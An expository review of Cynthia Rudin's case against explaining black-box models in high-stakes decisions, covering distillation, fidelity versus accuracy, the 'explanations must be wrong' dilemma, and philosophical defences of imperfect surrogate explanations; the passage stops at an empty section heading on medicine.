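# Replacing black-box models with interpretable students: Rudin's argument and the evidence

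## Black boxes, explanations and distilled students

In machine learning, a black box is a predictive model whose users cannot follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. Courts use such models to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk. One response to the opacity is to keep the model and attach an explanation to it. Another is to put a model that people can read in its place. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for the readable model wherever the stakes are high. (Later authors usually cite the paper by its 2019 journal version.)

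Distillation trains one model to imitate another. If the imitator is readable, it can be used to explain the black box or to replace it, so the dispute is partly about what we can conclude from a good imitation.

### Opaque models and readable ones

Rudin uses "black box" for two kinds of model: those too complicated for any person to understand, and those that may be simple enough but whose owners keep them secret. A large neural network is the first kind, because even someone who could see every number inside it could not tell why it scored one applicant above another. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, is only the second kind, on Rudin's reading of its documentation. Publishing a model would end the secrecy but would not make a complicated model understandable. A student model can in principle imitate both kinds, because training it requires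 only feeding the black box inputs and recording its outputs.

An inherently interpretable model is restricted in form so that its users can follow how it computes its predictions. There is no general test for this. Rudin treats interpretability as specific to each domain. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, find no universal consensus on what counts as interpretable, but they report general agreement that rules, point scores, regressions and decision trees are comprehensible when they are small.

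Two invented examples show what small means. Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. A rule list for the task might be:

1. If the patient missed two or more of the last five appointments, predict "miss".
2. Otherwise, if the booking is more than 60 days old and the patient has not confirmed it, predict "miss".
3. Otherwise, predict "attend".

The first rule that fits settles the matter, and the later ones no longer count. A points score for the same task adds everything up:

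| Fact about the booking | Points |
|---|---|
| Patient missed an appointment in the past year | +2 |
| Patient booked more than 30 days ahead | +1 |
| Patient is under 25 | +1 |
| Patient confirmed by phone | −2 |

The clinic predicts that a patient will miss the appointment if the total is 2 or more. A 22-year-old with a clean attendance record who booked 40 days ahead scores 2, and a phone call lowers the total to 0. A receptionist could calculate the score on paper and could also see that it leaves out factors such as the weather.

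Models like these can still come from data. Rudin describes a standard way of training them, which searches for the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size of the model},$$

where size might be the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Without some such pressure a rule-based model can become unreadable too. Rudin complains that older tree-building algorithms might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy.

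A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to describe how an already trained model behaves. It may be a counterfactual, which states the smallest change to the input that would have flipped the output (in Rudin's example, a refused borrower would have qualified with $1,000 less debt). Other explanations assign each input a share of the credit for a prediction, point to similar cases in the training data, or consist of an entire readable model fitted to mimic the opaque one. Unlike the clinic's points score, which is its own explanation, a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model's calculation and may not match it.

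### How distillation works

A student is a model trained to imitate another model, called the teacher. Someone trains the teacher in the usual way, runs it on a collection of inputs, records its outputs, and then trains the student to reproduce them.

Researchers were training simple models to imitate complex ones before the practice was called distillation. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree by querying a neural network. Ordinary tree-building has few training cases left near the bottom of the tree, so TREPAN generates new cases and has the network label them, which ensures that every split is based on at least 1,000 instances. In 1996 Leo Breiman and Nong Shang built "born-again trees" by using an ensemble (many models that vote or average) to create a dataset and then growing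 one tree from it. Vidal and Schiffer's *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) later used the name for trees that copy an ensemble exactly. In 2006 Bucilă and colleagues used what they called model compression to make models smaller. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, report that the resulting neural networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles they mimicked and were often just as accurate. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean extended this work in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) and named it "distillation". Craven and Shavlik had wanted a model that people could read, whereas the researchers who later worked on compression wanted one that took little computation to run. Their students were neural networks, smaller than their teachers but no easier to follow.

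The basic training objective, in the notation of Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, is a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{labels}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

The first loss is the ordinary one, which penalises the student for giving low probability to the true answer. The second penalises it for departing from the teacher. If the teacher gives class $j$ probability $t_j$ and the student gives it $s_j$, then

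$$L_{\text{teacher}} = -\sum_j t_j \log s_j,$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. At $\alpha = 0$ the student never sees a true label at all.

The teacher's outputs can teach a student more than the labels do because they contain more information. A label records only that a picture shows a BMW, but as Hinton and colleagues point out, a trained network also gives small probabilities to the wrong answers, with a much higher one for "garbage truck" than for "carrot". To keep these small probabilities from having almost no effect on the loss, they divide the raw scores of both models by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution. Their full objective also rescales the teacher term to compensate. On images of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when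 trained on the labels alone and 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened outputs.

Readable students often need fewer special techniques. Vidal and Ferry note that existing methods for finding optimal trees and rule lists could run unchanged with the teacher's outputs in place of the true labels. The size-penalised objective above would then count an example as misclassified when the student's prediction differs from the teacher's.

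A student's accuracy depends a good deal on the inputs used to train it. In *Distilling Model Knowledge*, Papamakarios (2015) compressed a 98.7% accurate ensemble for digit recognition into one small network, trained to match the ensemble's outputs. The student reached 97.5% accuracy when trained on real digit images but only 92.0% when trained on random noise, since most random inputs look nothing like digits.

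### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness to the computation

Accuracy is agreement with the truth: the share of patients for whom the clinic's prediction came true. Fidelity is agreement with another model. For a stated set of inputs,

$$F = \frac{\text{inputs on which student and teacher give the same output}}{\text{all inputs in the set}}.$$

Craven and Shavlik already defined the two separately this way, and *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) gives the same fraction for yes/no models. The fraction doesn't reflect how confident the models are. If a teacher gives "miss" a probability of 51% and a student gives it 99%, both output "miss" and count as agreeing. Where the probabilities matter, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) instead uses the average squared difference between them, again over a stated distribution of inputs.

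The word "stated" matters in these definitions because a fidelity figure is close to meaningless without the set of inputs it was measured on. A high figure may come mostly from easy cases. *AtomEx* (2026) fits points scores to an image classifier and reports about 99% fidelity, but most of its test images have little to do with the class being scored. Among images that the teacher rejected, the beagle score also rejected 99.8% of the unrelated ones but only 92.7% of those from closely related classes. For school buses, the rate on closely related classes was 87.4%.

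Faithfulness to the computation is a stronger requirement, met only if the reasons in the explanation are the ones the teacher actually computes with. If the clinic's black box relied on travel time and a student relied on postcode, the two models could agree on every patient in the records, provided that every patient north of the river had a long journey and nobody else did. Fidelity would be 100%, but "because of your postcode" would still be a false account of the black box. The difference would show once a new bus line shortened the journey. Rudin writes more generally that an explanation model can perform almost identically to a black box and "might use completely different features".

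### How far fidelity limits accuracy

Fidelity and accuracy are different quantities, but for yes/no predictions a simple inequality ties them together. Take one set of cases, and write $A_t$ and $A_s$ for the accuracy of teacher and student on it. Where the models agree, they are right together or wrong together, so those cases add equally to both accuracies. Any gap has to come from the remaining share, $1-F$. On each of those cases one model outputs yes and the other no, so exactly one of them is right. Let $d_s$ be the share of all cases on which they differ and the student is right, and $d_t$ the share on which they differ and the teacher is right. Then

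$$d_s + d_t = 1 - F \quad\text{and}\quad A_s - A_t = d_s - d_t.$$

Neither share can be negative, so the gap is widest when one of them takes up the whole of $1-F$:

$$|A_s - A_t| \le 1 - F.$$

Suppose the teacher is 80% accurate and the student is 95% faithful. Out of 1,000 cases, the teacher gets 800 right and the student differs from it on 50. The student gets 850 right if all 50 differences correct the teacher's mistakes, and 750 if they all replace correct answers with wrong ones, so its accuracy must lie between 75% and 85%. If the differences split evenly, its accuracy stays at 80%. With more than two possible answers, both models can be wrong when they differ, but this can only narrow the gap between their accuracies, so the inequality still holds.

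Craven and Shavlik published all three figures for four datasets, so we can see how close real students come to the maximum permitted gap. The last two columns follow from the others by subtraction.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Actual gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 2.7 points | 5.9 points |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 3.0 points | 14.3 points |
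| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 2.7 points | 7.6 points |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 1.4 points | 4.1 points |

The promoter tree (promoters are stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) has by far the lowest fidelity but loses only slightly more accuracy than the others, because it was right in roughly two out of five disagreements.

The inequality holds only if fidelity and both accuracies are measured on the same cases, and it concerns averages. If 5% of the clinic's patients need an interpreter, the two models could disagree about every one of them and fidelity could still be 95%.

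Two equally accurate models may also disagree often. If each is 80% accurate but they err on entirely different cases, they agree only 60% of the time. High agreement need not come from imitation. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with 55%, 75% and 95% accuracy. The first can agree with the third on at most 60% of cases, while the second must agree with it on at least 70%. As a control, they suggest distilling another student from an unrelated teacher and checking whether it matches the original teacher just as well.

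The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a given class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. These models perform about equally well, but they may use different features, make different predictions for the same person, and differ in how easy they are to understand.

### Surrogate or replacement

A student model can serve as a surrogate, which only explains decisions the teacher still makes, or as a replacement, which makes the decisions itself. Papamakarios describes replacement, writing that once a convenient model does the same job equally well, "we could just get rid of the cumbersome model". The same rule list can fill either role, but what counts as a defect depends on the role.

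If the student that is 95% faithful to an 80% accurate teacher happens to reach 85% accuracy, it is a clear improvement as a replacement. As a surrogate, it still gives a wrong account of one decision in twenty, even though the student had the right answer each time, because the teacher's answer is the one applied to the person affected. *AtomEx* notes that when the surrogate accepts an image the teacher rejects, the explanation describes the surrogate's error rather than the teacher's decision. Even where the outputs match, a surrogate offered as the reason for a decision also has to be faithful to the teacher's computation. A replacement meets this requirement automatically, since its own rules are the computation, but it has to be accurate on real outcomes among the people it will be used on. Fidelity is only indirect evidence of that accuracy, and only as strong as the inequality allows.

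A surrogate should ideally match its teacher perfectly, but a replacement that did so would be no more accurate than the teacher because, as Ba and Caruana observe, a perfect mimic repeats the teacher's mistakes. Stanton and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a student of identical design and found that adding more synthetic images to the training set raised fidelity but lowered test accuracy. When the teacher was a stronger ensemble of three networks, higher fidelity brought slightly higher accuracy. Whether a replacement should copy its teacher closely therefore seems to depend on how much better the teacher is than a student trained without one.

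Whether the student is meant to be a surrogate or a replacement therefore affects how it should be trained. For a surrogate, the natural setting is $\alpha = 0$, pure imitation, which Stanton and colleagues also used to study fidelity by itself. A replacement can be trained with some weight on the true labels. Hinton and colleagues found that a small weight helped, because a small student usually cannot match its teacher exactly and does better if its errors lean towards the correct answer.

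## Rudin's argument and what it implies for a faithful student

Rudin wants interpretable models to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, which Rudin considers the two main reasons anyone needs to understand a model. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a later survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), lists cases where interpretability is probably unnecessary. These include advertising and other low-stakes uses, tasks where the model is completely reliable and its explanation would be trivial, and outputs that a person can correct afterwards, such as an outline of the heart's chambers. A self-driving car needs an interpretable model however reliable it is, because after a crash someone will want to know the reason. Rudin also accepts training a black box to find out what accuracy is attainable, provided the work doesn't stop there.

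### Five charges against explained black boxes

Rudin first argues that black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models, although extra accuracy is the usual reason given for using them. The claim is strongest for structured data, or tables whose columns are meaningful by themselves, such as age or number of past arrests. Rudin's main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the significant gains came from reading the models, finding faults in the data and processing it again. In an interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin recalls that the repairs suggested by an early black box made no sense, whereas power engineers could criticise a simple model and so improve it. This is one project, described by someone who worked on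 it, but it shows how a readable model could end up more accurate than a black box that had matched it on the original data.

Rudin's second objection is that explanations are unfaithful to what the black box computes. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race, a student could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule based only on race, and a judge who read the rule would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake about COMPAS. She would rather call such students "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

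The third charge is that explanations can leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's output. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The survey compares this to an estate agent who says a price came from the roof and the backyard without saying how.

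Rudin's last two objections concern the people who work with the model. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests, but cannot tell how far to adjust an opaque score for it. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, over half of all surveys will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the share is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%, compared with about 5% for five entries.

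Even a perfectly faithful surrogate would address only some of these objections. A judge could use it to check whether the seriousness of the crime affects the decision. But the decision would still come from the black box, so a clerk would still have to type in all 130 factors. Only a replacement that needs fewer inputs would get rid of the resulting data-entry errors.

### The obstacles and the two policy proposals

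Rudin admits that interpretable models have problems of their own, and treats profit as the hardest to solve. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if a short rule list worked as well. It also has a reason to make a secret model complicated, since outsiders could easily reverse-engineer a simple one. Rudin sees policy as the only way to solve this problem.

Companies can reply that secrecy stops people from gaming the model. Rudin answers that a model open to gaming is probably badly designed, because improving one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. That argument seems inadequate for models built on correlations. The clinic's points score subtracts two points for a phone call, and a patient who knew this could phone without intending to turn up.

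The other serious obstacle is effort. Someone has to work out with experts what "readable" means in their field, clean the data, and then solve an optimisation problem that is hard in the worst case. Explanation methods mostly use derivatives, which make the computation much easier. Training a readable student is just as hard, because it requires the same search for the best small tree. That search has become easier, though. According to the 2021 survey, optimal-tree methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no variables in perhaps ten minutes. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report finding a seven-leaf tree for a credit dataset in 8.1 seconds.

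Rudin also mentions a belief that black boxes find "hidden patterns" that simpler models would miss. Rudin answers that an interpretable model might find and use the same pattern if the pattern matters enough to improve predictions, although this depends on the skill of whoever builds the model.

Rudin makes two policy proposals. The stronger one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box anyway might count as false advertising, and developers of interpretable models could receive a lump sum in place of licence fees. Rudin concedes that applying the ban too broadly could drive companies away from areas where machine learning would help. The weaker proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both proposals go beyond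 the kind of "right to an explanation" that people find in European data protection law, which in Rudin's reading doesn't clearly require the explanation to be accurate.

A readable student that matched its teacher's accuracy would trigger the ban, because it would be the equally good model the rule refers to. A student that fell short would prove much less, because some other readable model might still succeed. The reporting duty doesn't require proof that no such model exists, but it depends on an honest attempt to build one. Rudin complains that researchers tune their own methods carefully and competing methods badly, and a company selling a black box would have the same incentive. Rudin hopes that fear of criticism would keep companies careful.

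### "Explanations must be wrong" as a dilemma

The sentence "Explanations must be wrong" opens Rudin's second charge. The reason given is that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and then nobody would need the original. Written out in full, the argument might go like this:

1. An explanation of a black box is a readable model that gives an output for every input the black box accepts.
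2. Either its output differs from the black box's on some inputs, or it differs on none.
3. If it differs on some inputs, it is a wrong account of the black box there.
4. If it differs on none, it gives every answer that the black box gives.
5. A readable model that gives every answer the black box gives can make the black box's decisions.
6. Therefore, either the explanation is wrong somewhere, or nobody needs the black box.

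Rudin's argument shows only that a post-hoc explanation is either wrong or good enough to replace the black box. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) takes her to suggest the stronger claim that all such explanations must be wrong, and her wording invites that reading.

A perfectly faithful, readable student is an instance of Rudin's conclusion, not a counterexample to it, even though it is an explanation with no errors. Suppose someone distils a black box into a small decision tree and proves that the two never disagree. By step 5, the tree can then make the decisions in place of the black box, which is what Rudin recommended. The survey also concludes that if the approximation were perfect, "one would throw out the black box" and use the explanation as an interpretable model.

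The owner of the black box may still want to keep it, but hardly for its predictions. Publishing a perfect surrogate would give the product away, so a company whose business depends on secrecy has a reason to prefer surrogates with some errors.

### Testing the steps

Step 1 assumes that the explanation is readable, but a student can agree perfectly with a black box and still be unreadable. A second copy of a neural network, for example, agrees with the first on every input without explaining it. Trees can also be unreadable. Rudin and Zhong (2024) cite a theorem that a single, deeper tree can reproduce any boosted ensemble (many small trees whose weighted votes are added up). Such an ensemble therefore always has a perfect tree student, but that tree may be far too large to read. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, while one of depth 20 can have over a million. If the exact copy is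 too large, making it readable means cutting it down, and the smaller tree will usually disagree with the ensemble on some inputs.

Step 1 also leaves out explanations that make no predictions, such as saliency maps, so Rudin needs the other charges to deal with those.

The third step is hard to dispute as a statement about outputs, but it doesn't establish that the error makes the explanation useless. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a simplification can still give understanding to people who know where it differs from the model.

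How far the two models in step 4 have the same reasons depends on the inputs for which their predictions match. If they match for every possible combination of inputs, including combinations that no real patient has, the models must depend on the same inputs, because any change in postcode alone that altered the student's prediction would also alter the teacher's. Their intermediate steps could still have nothing in common. But most tests cover only recorded cases, and models that match on those cases can rely on entirely different inputs, as the postcode student and the travel-time teacher did.

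Data often allow models to perform about equally well while relying on quite different columns. In the 2024 paper, Rudin and colleagues took several models that predicted loan defaults about equally well and scrambled one column at a time to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees by 18%, but that of a readable additive model by only 1%. Scrambling a measure of how much revolving credit the borrower was using raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% and left the additive model unaffected. None of these models had learned to imitate another, so the figures don't describe students.

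Disagreement between outputs is easy to detect. The clinic can run the teacher and student on the same patient and withhold the explanation whenever their outputs differ. A patient who already knows the black box's decision needs only the student to make the comparison. But if both models output "miss" for different reasons, comparing outputs won't reveal the difference, and the explanation will look fine.

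An investigator who can query the black box with invented patients can test the reasons better, for instance by changing the travel time while keeping the postcode fixed. But Rudin points out that outsiders may not be able to query a proprietary model. It is also unclear what an explanation has to match to be faithful. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), one account might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while another might require only that removing the explanation lowers the model's score. The criteria examined there all test an explanation against the model's scores at chosen comparison points, and the form of an explanation, in the cases examined, doesn't determine what it claims about the model. So someone has to decide what "because of your postcode" means before testing it.

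Even if a student's outputs all match its teacher's, its readable rules don't establish that the teacher follows the same rules. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a parallel argument about scientific models and the phenomena they predict. Two models could both predict a phenomenon perfectly, each with a faithful explanation of its own workings, even if only one shared the phenomenon's structure. A scientist who had one of them could not tell from its predictions and explanation which one it was.

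This is a problem for a surrogate but not for a replacement, so the dilemma still holds if step 4 is only the claim that the answers are the same. Rudin adds in passing that in such a case the original model "would be interpretable". That goes too far, because a readable model with the same outputs would exist, but the original could be as hard to read as before.

### A replacement needs accuracy, not fidelity

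Step 5 holds as long as "answers" covers everything the clinic uses. A student that matches only the yes/no predictions cannot replace the teacher if staff also rank patients by their probability of missing an appointment. If the student matches the teacher only on past patients, it may differ on new ones.

More importantly, a replacement doesn't need this much agreement. Suppose that among the clinic's 1,000 patients there are 200 whose attendance is a coin toss that no available information could predict. The black box has picked up accidental patterns in its training data and predicts "miss" for an intricate selection of 100 of them. A readable student predicts "attend" for all 200 and agrees with the black box about everyone else. Its fidelity is only 90%, but each model would be right about 100 of the 200 on average, so their expected accuracy is the same and the student would still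 be a good replacement.

This means the dilemma understates Rudin's case. A black box can be unnecessary even when every readable explanation of it is wrong somewhere. According to the survey, explaining a black box means approximating one fixed function, whereas someone building an interpretable model can choose from the whole Rashomon set of about equally accurate models. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a loss of accuracy when approximating the black box, but not when building an interpretable model.

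The 2024 paper argues that simple models do well on many real problems because the outcomes are noisy. Noise makes complicated models overfit, so analysts have to simplify, and many different simple models end up performing about equally well. But a fixed black box normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input. A student trained only on those outputs has no noise to average away and has to reproduce a complicated function, so the paper expects a trade-off between the student's simplicity and how well it fits the teacher. The argument for expecting an accurate simple model thus applies to students trained on real outcomes, and much less to those that only imitate a black box. If no small tree copies a black box well, a simple model trained on real outcomes may still be accurate, so the failure doesn't show that the task needs a black box.

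### From 90% fidelity to distrust

Rudin also argues that if an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. In her view, nobody can then trust the explanations, so nobody can trust the black box either.

The tenth is a minimum, because it leaves out cases where the outputs match but the reasons don't. The disagreements can also be concentrated among the patients the model flags. Say the clinic's black box predicts "miss" for 100 of 1,000 patients, and the surrogate predicts "attend" for everyone. Fidelity is again 90%, but the surrogate disagrees with the black box on every patient who might want to know why they were flagged.

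Distrusting all the explanations is a larger step from here than Rudin makes it look. The clinic can find the 100 disagreements by running both models and discard those explanations. For the other 900 patients, it knows that the outputs match, but not that the two models reach them for the same reasons. The survey adds that when the models disagree, the user may be unable to tell whether the black box is wrong or only the explanation is.

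The last step, from the explanations to the black box, doesn't follow as stated. A black box that is 95% accurate remains so however badly someone explains it, and the low fidelity may only mean that the student was too small. Conversely, a student could agree 99% of the time with a teacher that is hardly better than chance. It does follow that a poor explanation gives nobody a reason to trust the black box, though there might be other reasons, such as a trial on real outcomes.

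Rudin's best reply is that accuracy figures can mislead too. One neural network for chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment, not the patient's condition. The survey describes a model for in vitro fertilisation whose reported performance was inflated by many obvious cases in the sample. These are good reasons to see how a model works before relying on it, but they would apply just as much to a black box whose surrogate agreed with it on 100% of the test cases, so the argument depends little on the 90% figure. The survey claims more carefully that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and reading one may well lead a user to reject it.

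### What Rudin has said since

In the original paper, Rudin allowed that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, but said she had not yet encountered one despite working in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Rudin and Carlson (2019) were less guarded in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, telling analysts that they could "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even for deep neural networks.

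The 2021 survey turned the position into five principles, roughly as follows:

1. Interpretability means obeying constraints that depend on the domain.
2. It allows users to decide whether to trust a model, and the decision may be no.
3. Nobody should assume that it costs accuracy.
4. Analysts should expect to revise their measures of performance and interpretability as they work.
5. For high-stakes decisions, people should use interpretable models "if possible" and not explained black boxes.

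The survey also distinguishes interpretability from sparsity, which means using few terms or rules. Rudin and colleagues find no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they say there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, especially for extremely small models. The trade-off with sparsity matters for a student that is readable because it is small.

For images, the survey uses a looser idea of interpretability. It includes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a bird's head with a typical blue jay's head, and reports that these networks match black boxes in accuracy. A reader can follow the comparison but not how the network computes the similarity. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) warns that many supposedly interpretable designs later turned out not to give faithful explanations,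 and cites attention, a mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input. With a points score, the calculation a person reads is the one the model performs. So the claim that interpretable models explain themselves is much safer for rules and scores than for image networks.

Rudin's policy demands have become firmer in criminal justice. With the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, Rudin argued that the government should carry a "substantial burden" to justify black box AI in criminal cases (Garrett and Rudin, 2023). *The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) calls for a presumption in favour of models that lawyers, judges and jurors can fully understand, unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. This is firmer because the original ban applied only once an equally accurate interpretable model existed, while a presumption requires the government to make its case first.

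Rudin's later work is more precise about where the accuracy claim holds. The 2024 paper recommends interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions, except when the model is 100% accurate, nobody needs a reason, or there is "no practical way" to build an interpretable one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, ties the absence of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to noisy outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default. Rudin acknowledges that enormously complex neural networks dominate in vision and language, where she regards the right answer as essentially fixed by the input.

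Rudin has not withdrawn the claim about high-stakes applications. In another interview, Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, Rudin says interpretable models did as well as black boxes or better in every application she has studied, and would bar black boxes from high-stakes decisions "unless there's a compelling reason". But that record covers only the problems one researcher chose to work on, many of them with noisy outcomes, where Rudin's own theory predicts simple models will do well. It is weak evidence about tasks that depend on free text. Rudin told AIhub in August 2026 that "we currently have no idea" how to make large language models interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. If a high-stakes task required such a model, the task would seem to fall under the "no practical way" exception, unless the stakes were a reason not to use a model at all.

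## The defence of imperfect explanations

Several philosophers argue that a surrogate with errors can still teach people something, since scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. They could be right even if Rudin is also right that a surrogate is either wrong somewhere or good enough to replace the black box.

### Surrogates and the ideal gas law

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends surrogates against the charge that they merely rationalise what a black box does. Fleisher sets out this "rationalization objection" roughly as follows:

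1. A surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
2. Its outputs sometimes differ from the black box's.
3. An explanation with both faults probably doesn't give much understanding.
4. Therefore, surrogates don't give much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and agrees with Rudin that a perfect readable copy would make the black box unnecessary. The defence depends on rejecting the third premise.

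Fleisher's main example is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one decision at a time. When the clinic's black box flags a patient, LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, perhaps with a shorter journey or a later booking, and has the black box classify each one. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these classifications, counting the copies closest to the real record most heavily. This sum is a small student that imitates the black box only for patients much like this one, and its largest weights serve as the explanation.

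Fleisher compares this with the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a gas to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no room and never attracted each other. The van der Waals equation corrects for both:

$$\left(P + \frac{a n^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT,$$

where $a$ reflects the attraction between molecules and $b$ their size. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the simple law gives a pressure only 0.4% higher than the corrected equation does. Squeeze the same gas into half a litre, and the simple law gives about 50 bar where the corrected equation gives about 40.

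People still learn something from the simple law, such as why a sealed can may burst in a fire. On Fleisher's account, someone understands why a thing happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about its causes, even if other parts of the explanation are false, and can use that information, for instance to say what would have changed the result.

A falsehood can improve an explanation when it makes a model simple enough to follow, shows which factors make no difference, or removes some real influences so that one pattern stands out. For example, biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing bat population to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Fleisher finds all three benefits in LIME. Its weighted sum is simple, it sets unimportant features to zero, and it covers only small changes, which are the ones a patient or borrower could most easily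 make.

The zeros seem to be the weak point of the comparison. A physicist who sees a model with no forces between molecules knows that this is false and takes it to mean that the forces hardly matter here. A patient who sees a zero next to "travel time" will probably read it as a fact about the black box. Yet Fleisher acknowledges that a large enough change in a feature LIME treats as unimportant could alter the decision.

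Fleisher also admits that LIME often disagrees with SHAP, another method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, and that successful uses may be fairly rare at present. The argument shows only that they are possible in principle.

### Toy models and deceptive models

LIME explains one decision at a time, but Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* focuses more on students that imitate the whole black box, such as short rule lists and small trees. Páez calls them toy surrogate models, after the extremely simple models that scientists use for teaching and exploration.

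Páez doesn't think surrogate models are ordinary scientific idealizations. Some idealizations are temporary, and scientists hope to restore the missing detail once they have better mathematics or faster computers, but restoring all the detail to a surrogate would only recreate the black box. Other idealizations keep only the factors that made the difference, which should leave one right answer. Páez points out that equally accurate simple models can use different features, so they can't all be right about which factors those are.

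This second argument is weaker than it looks. Two of Páez's three main examples, a checklist for releasing defendants before trial and a rule list for stroke risk, were built from real outcomes and did not imitate a black box. A surrogate is accurate to the extent that it matches what the black box computes, and an investigator with access can check this by querying the black box.

Páez rejects both comparisons and judges a surrogate by what it enables people to do. They understand the black box if they can use it successfully and work out how its output would change with different inputs. The surrogate has to approximate the black box reasonably well, and researchers have to test whether real users can read it. Bastani and colleagues ran such a test with a decision tree extracted from a random forest (an ensemble of many trees) that rated patients' risk of type 2 diabetes. People answered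 more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a rule list. But a correct reading of the tree is correct about the forest only where the two agree. User tests are also uncommon. In a survey Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included one.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what separates a legitimate idealization from a deceptive one, and begins with a case from Dutch environmental policy. To save computation, a model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped. The ideal gas law also contains falsehoods, yet it is a legitimate idealization, so falsehood alone can't explain what was wrong with the nitrogen model.

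Sullivan asks whether the distortions suit the purpose of the explanation, and whether they leave the factors that matter intact. One possible test requires the surrogate $e$ to give the same output as the black box $b$ everywhere:

$$b(x) = e(x) \quad\text{for every input } x.$$

Another concerns the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant to a particular decision. If $X$ is the full set of features for that case, removing any group $Y$ of the supposedly irrelevant ones should leave the black box's decision unchanged:

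$$b(X - Y) = b(X).$$

The first test requires perfect fidelity, which an imperfect explanation can't have. The second is more useful here because it can detect a surrogate that has high fidelity but gives the wrong reasons. The postcode student ignores travel time, so it would fail the second test if changing travel time alone changed the teacher's decision.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied the second test. On the first test, the best method in one comparison came close to 85% agreement, and LIME often scored lower. Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably distort more than the irrelevant details. One could relax either test to require only that a surrogate pass with high probability. Sullivan thinks this could be good enough for debugging, but a person affected by a decision may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

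Even an idealization that passes can mislead people who don't know it is one. According to Sullivan, the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealizes, whereas many people who receive AI explanations don't know how machine learning works. Developers are in a much better position because they can query the black box as often as they like and find where the surrogate's outputs are wrong, although this won't show them where its reasons are wrong.

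### The dispute in medicine

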